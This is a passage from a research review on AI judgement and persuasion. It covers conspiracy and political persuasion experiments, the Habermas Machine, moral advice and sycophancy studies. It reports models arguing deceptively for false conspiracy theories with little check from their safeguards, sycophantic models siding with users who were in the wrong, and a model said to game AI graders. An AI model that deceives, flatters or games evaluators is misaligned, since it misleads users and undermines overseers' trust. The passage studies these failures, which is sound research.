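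In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. That last weakness matters for the briefings and strategic analysis in Forethought's design sketches. An official who gets twenty accurate findings in the wrong order may never read the one that should change the decision, and checking each finding against its source wouldn't reveal the problem.

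Models also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog's first plan for teaching AI philosophy, in which the best systems grade the next generation, because a judge that favours its own style would pass that bias on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a related fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he calls very intelligent but very unwise, and skilled at producing what an AI grader will rate highly whether or not the user wanted it (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). This is one user's opinion, but it fits Astra's poor results in both Wang's rerun and Hong's test.

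Epoch AI's tasks come from one organisation, whose staff set the standard and graded the work. They know better than any outsider what good work looks like there, but they may mark down a sound approach because it differs from their own.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Bad judgement in a nuclear crisis could be catastrophic, far worse than the few months wasted on a mistaken research proposal. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

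At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games Payne ran, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to make concessions or withdraw. By contrast, the Cuban missile crisis ended when both sides made concessions.

These results are weak evidence of what the same models would tell a real president. Payne asked them to play leaders in a contest that one side could win, and a model may have treated it as fiction, drawing on the many novels and war games in which crises escalate. As an adviser, the same model could recommend a settlement that it would never choose as a player. The setting also made a large difference, since GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. No humans played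 the same 21 games, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

Payne's games have no answer key. A strategist might defend a limited nuclear strike in a particular game as the least bad move available, and Payne can't replay history to check whether the strategist is right. The games do show that the models don't automatically show restraint. A government could learn more by giving the models' advice to experienced officials in a crisis exercise and comparing their decisions with those of officials who worked without it.

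The study is more relevant to Forethought's proposal for scenario planning, in which AI systems would play the main actors in hundreds of simulated futures. If the simulated leaders never make concessions, plans that depend on a rival backing down will look hopeless, and a user might reject a plan that would have kept the peace.

### A lasting gap or a lag

AI does much better when researchers can measure the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste by giving models eight open-ended problems in AI development and letting them design one experiment after another. A separate AI system wrote the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing for its experiments and at about a thirtieth of the cost. But Sherburn chose the problems and the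 measure of success in advance.

| Test | Where the answers come from | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Measured results | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | Best expert on each task = 1 |
| Decision theory questions | Logic and calculation | 98% | About 100% possible |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Mostly expert ratings | 73.6 | About 91 possible |
| TASTE | Expert preferences | 60% | 77% for researchers |

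In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The gap may last partly because skills learned on checkable problems may not transfer to open-ended ones. Cooper and colleagues found that letting 2025 models reason at length before answering made little difference to how well they judged critiques, though it had greatly improved their mathematics and programming. Their best guess was that developers had mostly trained this kind of reasoning on problems with checkable answers. If so, Finnveden's hope of carrying methods over from questions with known answers looks less promising, at least for the models of that time.

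Choosing the research question may be harder still. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. frmsaul (2026) similarly argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI can take over "number-go-up" tasks in AI safety, where anyone can check a numerical result, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

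The other reading is that AI is only behind on open-ended judgement and may catch up. The steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index supports this, and so does the large improvement on TASTE when Baig and colleagues hid a distracting question. They think future models could close the gap with human researchers. Developers have also had far less material to train on, since a few thousand expert ratings is a small supply compared with the mathematics and programming problems that software can mark automatically.

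The two readings are easy to confuse because a gap can grow while both abilities improve. Suppose AI's skill at building technology rises from 50 to 90 on some common scale while its judgement rises from 40 to 60. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, but the AI's advice is much better. For survival, though, even a temporary lag could be disastrous if it lasted through an intelligence explosion.

Scores for judging arguments have clearly risen, so the evidence at present favours the view that this ability is lagging but improving. The evidence is much less encouraging for choosing projects and questions. Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but performed near chance on TASTE, so progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. A critique of an argument contains nearly everything a judge needs, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on how the world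 will respond to it. TASTE is also too small and noisy to reveal a slow improvement.

### What each reading means for moral reflection

If the gap lasts, AI could still help with parts of moral reflection that people can check, such as finding a contradiction or a false factual claim. It would help less with noticing that a society has been asking the wrong questions. This limitation is serious if Williams is right that moral catastrophes often go unrecognised. For example, a legislature might use AI to improve every clause of a law on the ownership of digital workers without anyone asking whether digital workers should be owned.

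If better training data closes the gap, models will agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. That would make careful criticism easy to get, but it wouldn't show that the models had found moral truths the experts had missed. If every rater wrongly assumed that very simple minds can't suffer, a model with a perfect score would probably make the same mistake, and a model that avoided it would lose marks. Rating the strength of arguments separately from their conclusions reduces this risk, though the raters' intuitions still affect which arguments they find strong.

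Most existing tests of moral reasoning have a worse form of this problem. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests usually measure whether a model's values match people's attitudes, and that far fewer measure whether it can reason from a principle to a verdict. A model could score well on a test that compares its values with people's attitudes by repeating the prejudices of its time.

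Researchers could look for signs that a model judges better than expert raters by counting how often its objections lead them to revise their ratings. Cooper has already compared her ratings with those of the strongest AI judges on the cases where they disagreed most. But an expert might change a rating because the objection was correct or merely because it was persuasive, and the count alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

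## Experiments on what AI advice does to people's beliefs

Researchers can use questions with known answers to separate correct advice from merely persuasive advice. They randomly assign people to a good adviser, a bad one or none, and compare how accurate each group's answers are. These experiments show that an accurate model doesn't always make its users more accurate.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

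In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 online participants for six numerical forecasts, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, which was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group got an older model that offered no forecasts.

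Participants' average error was 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the deliberately poor one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. It is surprising that the poor assistant helped at all, because its own forecasts were worse than the good one's on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

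A question about bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power, distorted the comparison. Many people seem to have answered with bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. Users of the poor assistant gave much higher answers and so came closer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues ran this analysis only after seeing the results, so the ranking of the two assistants is tentative.

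Bad advice can still help if its errors cancel the user's own. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people moved about 55% of the way from their first forecast towards the advice when it came from a personal AI system or a human expert, and 65% when it came from a company's AI system. Suppose the right answer is 100, someone first guesses 60, and the advice is 130. Moving 55% of the way takes them to 98.5, which is almost right. If they had first guessed 110, the same advice would have taken them to 121, increasing their error from 10 to 21. Something similar may explain the result of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment with 300 people in which seeing badly calibrated AI output improved their calibration.

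On this account, poor advice should help people who know least the most, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no such difference between more and less skilled forecasters. Xu and colleagues note that the trial doesn't isolate why the assistants helped. It also doesn't show how people would have done without any chatbot, since the control group had one.

GPT-4 Turbo was a much weaker forecaster than the systems that the Forecasting Research Institute now places level with superforecasters. With a strong model, the user may make the model's forecast worse. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested this in a pilot with 78 adults in teams of three, who forecast live questions from Polymarket. Fourteen of the 26 teams had a language model. On a Brier score multiplied by 100, where lower is better, people without AI averaged 14.7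 and the models alone averaged 5.5. The average for people with AI works out at about 13.6, so they gained only about an eighth of what they would have gained by copying the models.

That average combines very different results. Nine people who argued back and forth with the model scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5. Another 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 10.4. The remaining nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, worse than the 25 they would have got by always saying 50%. This suggests a risk for officials who consult AI after making up their minds. But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, and those who did best were also more curious and humble to begin with, so how they used the model may not explain their accuracy.

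Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and didn't give answers. A somewhat larger share of them reasoned well with it, but they rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

### Talking people out of false beliefs, and into them

People who believe a conspiracy theory may be more invested in their belief than forecasters are in their predictions, and many psychologists had doubted that evidence could change their minds. In a study published in Science in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them against the theory for three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later.

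Later studies found that such conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. Researchers also used similar methods on scepticism about vaccines and climate change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to conspiracy theories about events still developing.

Correcting one belief doesn't necessarily teach people to judge the next claim for themselves. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment with about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged news items with the help of a chatbot, a written explanation, some links or nothing, and about a week later they all judged items unaided. As the title indicates, using the chatbot did not always make people better at judging news on their own.

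All of these studies used AI to correct people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also had AI argue for false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued for or against it, at random. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it.

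The standard version of GPT-4o had nearly the same effects, because its safeguards hardly ever stopped it from promoting a conspiracy theory. People who heard the case for a theory rated the model's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more. They evidently couldn't tell from the conversation that the model was misleading them.

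A second AI conversation, which corrected the false claims, more than reversed the damage. In the first experiment, belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were ideal for a correction. It came immediately, the correcting model had the full transcript, and the researchers had just told people that the first model might have lied, a warning people don't get when a chatbot makes a false claim outside an experiment.

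### What makes AI politically persuasive

Most political opinions can't be scored as true or false, but researchers can check the facts that an AI system uses to change them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this for conversations in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved about 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

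The most effective instruction was to tell the model to give people facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values had less effect. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

Training for persuasion mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to rank possible replies by how likely they were to change someone's mind, then used the top one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group that wanted to persuade people wouldn't need the largest models.

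The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. When a later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Such conversations contained an average of 22.1 factual claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

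Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and the number of false claims made no clear difference once the total was accounted for. Apparently, when models are pushed to produce more facts, they start to get them wrong and listeners don't notice.

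Few people can persuade as well as AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

### Measuring the advantage of truth

Persuasive AI is good for people's beliefs if it persuades them of true things much more easily than of false ones. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought calls this "asymmetric persuasion" and lists it among the abilities that developers should try to increase. It can be written as

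asymmetry = t − f

where t is how far people move towards the truth when an AI system argues for it, and f is how far they move towards a falsehood when the system argues for that. If the asymmetry is zero, a conversation with AI is as good at misleading people as at informing them.

To measure how AI advice affects people's beliefs, researchers need questions with known answers, a record of what people believed beforehand, and a way to know what they would have answered without the AI. They then randomly assign people to hear the AI argue for either the true answer or the false one.

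*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows why that last requirement matters. People earned money for correct answers on a quiz with two options per question. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. Many people would have chosen the right answer without any advice, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much more persuasive Claude was when it argued for the truth.

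People got 88.6% of the quiz right when Claude argued truthfully and 54.3% when it argued deceptively. How much Claude helped or harmed accuracy depends on how people would score alone. If they would get 71.5% right, the truthful arguments raised accuracy by 17.1 points and the deceptive ones lowered it by 17.2, so the asymmetry between gain and loss would be almost zero. If they would get only 60% right, the gain would be 28.6 points, the loss 5.7, and the asymmetry 22.9. Liu and colleagues therefore had 180 people take the quiz alone. Compared with this group, Claude significantly raised accuracy when it was truthful and significantly lowered it when it was deceptive.

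Claude outperformed the human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, by 3.5 points when both argued for the truth and by 10.3 points when both argued for a falsehood. The lead may have been smaller for the truth partly because truthful persuaders' success rates were already close to 100%, leaving little room to improve. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that replacing human persuaders with AI would favour the truth.

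The conspiracy experiments measure the asymmetry more directly, because all participants started out unsure. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so participants who became less confident in a theory nearly always moved closer to the truth.

| Model | Towards the truth (t) | Towards the falsehood (f) | Asymmetry (t − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
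| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 |

The first two asymmetries are too small to distinguish from zero. The last three, from models allowed to invent evidence, differ in both size and direction, so there is no sign of a general advantage for the truth. In an earlier experiment with 1,199 people, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of news headlines more than honest ones did, which is a negative asymmetry (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). In 2024 Finnveden pointed to a test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things, but the later results make that look less like a general rule.

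Developers can, however, make a model better at correcting people than at misleading them. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at misleading people and barely changed how well it corrected them. Sometimes it began assembling true facts in favour of a theory and ended up arguing against it. Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

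This protection has two gaps. First, GPT-4o still increased belief in false theories when it had to be truthful, because it could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. A tool that checks claims one at a time, as provenance tracing would, might miss this. Second, a model can refuse to argue for a falsehood only if it can identify the claim as false. It may be able to do this for the claim that the moon landings were faked, but not in the same way for claims about a disputed moral question or the effects of a new treaty.

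Two other findings are more favourable to the truth. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its support by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for it did not increase that share by more than 8.8 points with any model. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, false beliefs from AI might spread less easily than corrections.

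AI can still improve beliefs without any asymmetry, provided that it argues for the truth often enough. If q is the share of conversations in which it does, then

average movement towards the truth = q × t − (1 − q) × f

With the first row's figures, people break even when q, the share of conversations that favour the truth, is 53%. If q is 90%, they move 9.5 points towards the truth on average. With the truthful version of GPT-4o, the break-even share falls to 29%. People who talk to mostly honest systems should therefore end up better informed. But this benefit comes from the systems' honesty, and people's own judgement does little to protect them if someone instructs a system to deceive them.

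### Learning whom to trust

People might protect themselves over time by noticing which advisers are usually right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Each participant discussed five puzzles in science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people on the fifth.

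When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

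Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true claims only when people were already very confident of their answer. This makes sense because the puzzles were hard. Students in a separate test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing, and people who know nothing about a subject have little to check an argument against. The advantage is therefore likely to be smallest on unfamiliar questions, which include many of the strategic and moral choices that an intelligence explosion would bring. Those choices also provide little of the feedback that helped people in this experiment. Publishing an AI system's record on settled questions could supply some of that feedback, at least for forecasts.

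### From paid volunteers to real decisions

The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers or students, and researchers paid most of them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with AI in ordinary life, so the effects outside a survey could be much smaller. Ministers and company leaders know more about their subject than these volunteers and have staff who can challenge a false claim, but they may have stronger reasons to prefer one conclusion. The conspiracy experiments that tested both directions included only people who were unsure, and committed believers or sceptics might react differently.

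Most of the experiments also measured the effect of only a single conversation or a short series. Repeated use could weaken the effect, as when Claude became less persuasive over the course of Liu and colleagues' quiz, or strengthen it if people come to depend on an assistant. No one knows how long false beliefs from AI last, because researchers who deceive participants have to tell them the truth before they leave. Researchers have therefore measured f only for minutes. They can follow people for months after correcting them, and the 2024 study shows that t can persist for two months.

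Beliefs are also only part of a decision. Suppose a minister will stop a project if she thinks it more likely than not to cause serious harm. A conversation that lowers her estimate from 55% to 43% changes what she does, but one that lowers it from 90% to 78% doesn't. An experiment that measured only beliefs would show the same 12-point effect in both cases.

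## Experiments on group deliberation and moral advice

The persuasion experiments mostly paired one person with one chatbot, but societies usually settle moral questions through arguments among people who disagree. Research on AI that helps groups deliberate comes closest to an experiment on collective moral reflection. Researchers have also begun to study what happens when individuals ask AI for moral advice.

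### The Habermas Machine

The best-known deliberation system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which is designed to write a statement that everyone in a small group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

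In a typical group, five members each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions, and a second predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful drafts. The members rank these themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system then writes revised statements that address the criticisms, and the members rank those too. Each question takes about fifteen minutes, and the members never speak to each other.

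Suppose the drafts are A (lower the voting age), B (lower it for local elections only) and C (keep it at 18), and the predicted rankings are these:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| One | B | A | C |
| Two | C | B | A |

B beats A by three votes to two, because the members who want to keep the present age prefer B to A. It also beats C by three to two, so it wins although it is only one person's favourite. The procedure is good at finding compromises like this, but it does not test whether 16-year-olds would vote wisely.

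Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 439 people in 75 groups and paying one random member of each group a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs with a little training, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat a professional. The AI's statements were also longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not noticeably fairer as summaries of what the group had written.

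The main experiments, with 1,692 people, measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. If four people agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Views didn't converge in another 75 groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

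So the mediated statement seems to have brought people's views closer together, which reading other people's opinions did not do. The AI may not have been essential, though, because in the comparison with human mediators, views converged in much the same way when the human's statement won. The AI's clearest advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes. That speed could make mediation available to groups that would never hire a mediator.

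Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system ignored minorities. On average 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view the same weight. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%. The majority still gained supporters more often than the minority did.

Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly. In separate groups, they discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements had caused the shifts. The results are mildly encouraging for the hope that reflection leads different people to similar values. But the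 groups came from one country and used one AI system, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that real ones include.

### Later tests and rival designs

Later work has mostly tried new designs, with less favourable results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people worked in groups of three to decide how to divide $7,200 of real donations among charities. Each discussion was a five-minute live chat, usually with an AI facilitator. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went, which gave participants a reason to seek agreement.

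The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having a facilitator. Their main reason was that the discussion felt more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that people didn't participate any more equally. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

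This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because a chatbot that interrupts a short conversation is very different from a system that collects private opinions and drafts a statement. But it shows that participants' approval is a poor guide to whether an AI facilitator has helped. Someone who asked only whether people liked the facilitator would have judged the experiment a success and missed the effect on the donations.

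Other designers disagree about how much of the deliberation people should do themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the main limit, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI characters based on real people's voices to teach users to find consensus themselves. DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks that AI agents that argue in people's place, and systems that generate consensus without people ever meeting, could weaken the public's ability to deliberate.

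Organisers have begun to use simpler tools in real consultations. Polis groups people by how they vote on each other's short statements and identifies the statements that different groups support. Talk to the City summarises large numbers of written or spoken contributions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks such tools could let many more people take part without making the discussion shallower, but warns about biased summaries, opaque processes and private control of the software. Controlled evidence from settings like these is only starting to appear. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment run in spring 2026 with about 400 Finnish students. It separates the use of AI to help people learn about an issue from its use to combine their views.

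### Agreement and being right

Suppose five British politicians had used the Habermas Machine in 1787 to discuss the slave trade. Two wanted to leave it alone, two wanted better conditions on the ships, and one wanted to abolish it. A statement calling for better conditions might have satisfied all five. By the measures above, the session would have been a success, because it reduced division and produced a statement that even the abolitionist accepted. In 1788, Parliament did limit the number of people each ship could carry, but it didn't ban the trade until nineteen years later.

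The enslaved people of 1787 had the most at stake, but they would not have been in the group. A better voting rule can't fix this, because the system gives weight only to people who write opinions. Animals, future generations and perhaps digital beings would be excluded in the same way.

Agreement can also come from conformity. Xia, Wang and colleagues explain in *Consensus or Diversity?* that people in a minority may move towards what they take to be the group's norm because they compare themselves with others. The Habermas Machine reduces this pressure by keeping opinions private, but the minority still learns the norm from a statement presented as the group's common view. Tessler and colleagues add that the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

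*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, and that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly to treating democracy's problems as ones that technology can solve.

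The system's designers have replied to part of this. People can endorse a statement that accurately describes their disagreement, so common ground needn't mean that everyone holds the same view. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that the voting rule is a separate, visible part of the system that organisers could change to give minorities more weight. An earlier version was tested with rules ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. But somebody has to choose the rule, which is itself a moral question on which people disagree.

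### How people respond to moral advice

People often rate AI's moral reasoning highly. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans judged GPT-4o's ethical advice to be slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher. These ratings measure readers' impressions, which depend on the advice's clarity and tone as well as on whether it is right.

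People can rate AI moral advice highly without wanting to ask for it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants' willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice averaged 2.4 on a scale where 3 meant "somewhat". People also seem to support AI that checks whether others are following moral rules more than AI that makes moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found this difference in an experiment with 302 people. Participants who considered the checking role were about twice as likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives.

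This reluctance may not protect people from being influenced. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,269 people on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants read advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unspecified moral adviser. The advice moved their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. This counts against the idea that AI will improve moral reflection by giving people better reasons, since the reasons hardly seem to have mattered here. People may have followed the advice because they were glad to have someone else settle an unpleasant dilemma.

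*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot is trying to change their values. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued for a different rating, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

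| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| None (control) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

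A more serious weakness is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The control acts wouldn't reveal this drift, because their ratings averaged close to the middle from the start and movements from opposite ends would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. Even so, the study is small, and a larger one that randomised the direction of the chatbot's push would be much more convincing.

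Participants' explanations in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggest that the effect varies from person to person. One had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI argued that the situation was ambiguous. Another thought of the AI as a soulless machine that calculates how many lives to save.

### Advice that depends on the wording

AI that influences people's moral judgements should at least give the same advice however a question is worded. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that several leading models often changed their advice when the wording changed. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so a model might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet?" The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting.

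A user who asks only once will never see the contradiction. Newer models may do better, but such problems hadn't disappeared by 2026, since some models judged the safety proposals differently when their order changed. Software could correct this fault fairly easily by asking each question in several ways and telling the user when the answers conflict.

### Sycophantic advice

An adviser can give consistent advice and still regularly flatter people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

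Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight exchanges. The model either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those who met disapproval. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were two or three times larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply.

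Even so, people rated the flattering model's answers as better. They trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the advice came from a human and others that it came from AI. People trusted the advice less when told it came from AI, but the flattery affected them just as much.

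These results compare flattery with criticism, not with balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. The difference may therefore have arisen because the critical model made people more willing to apologise, while the flattering one had little effect. More apologies aren't always an improvement. In the live conversations, the researchers randomly chose whether the model would approve, so some people who had done nothing wrong presumably came away feeling guilty.

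*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made them no more likely to blame the other person, and no less able to see that person's point of view, than one with a neutral model. A three-week trial with 1,364 people found no difference in intellectual humility. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that part of the earlier gap came from the critical model.

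The harm was different in the longer trial. People who talked to the sycophantic model became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.5 versus 5.7 out of 7). They also came to see the sycophantic model as nearly as good as friends and family for personal advice. This could matter for moral reflection because friends and family are often the ones who tell people they have behaved badly.

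When 500 people tried three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. The main reasons they gave were that it understood them and was easy to talk to. If developers let users choose, or train models on what users like, most people will get an adviser that makes moral reflection less likely.

### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

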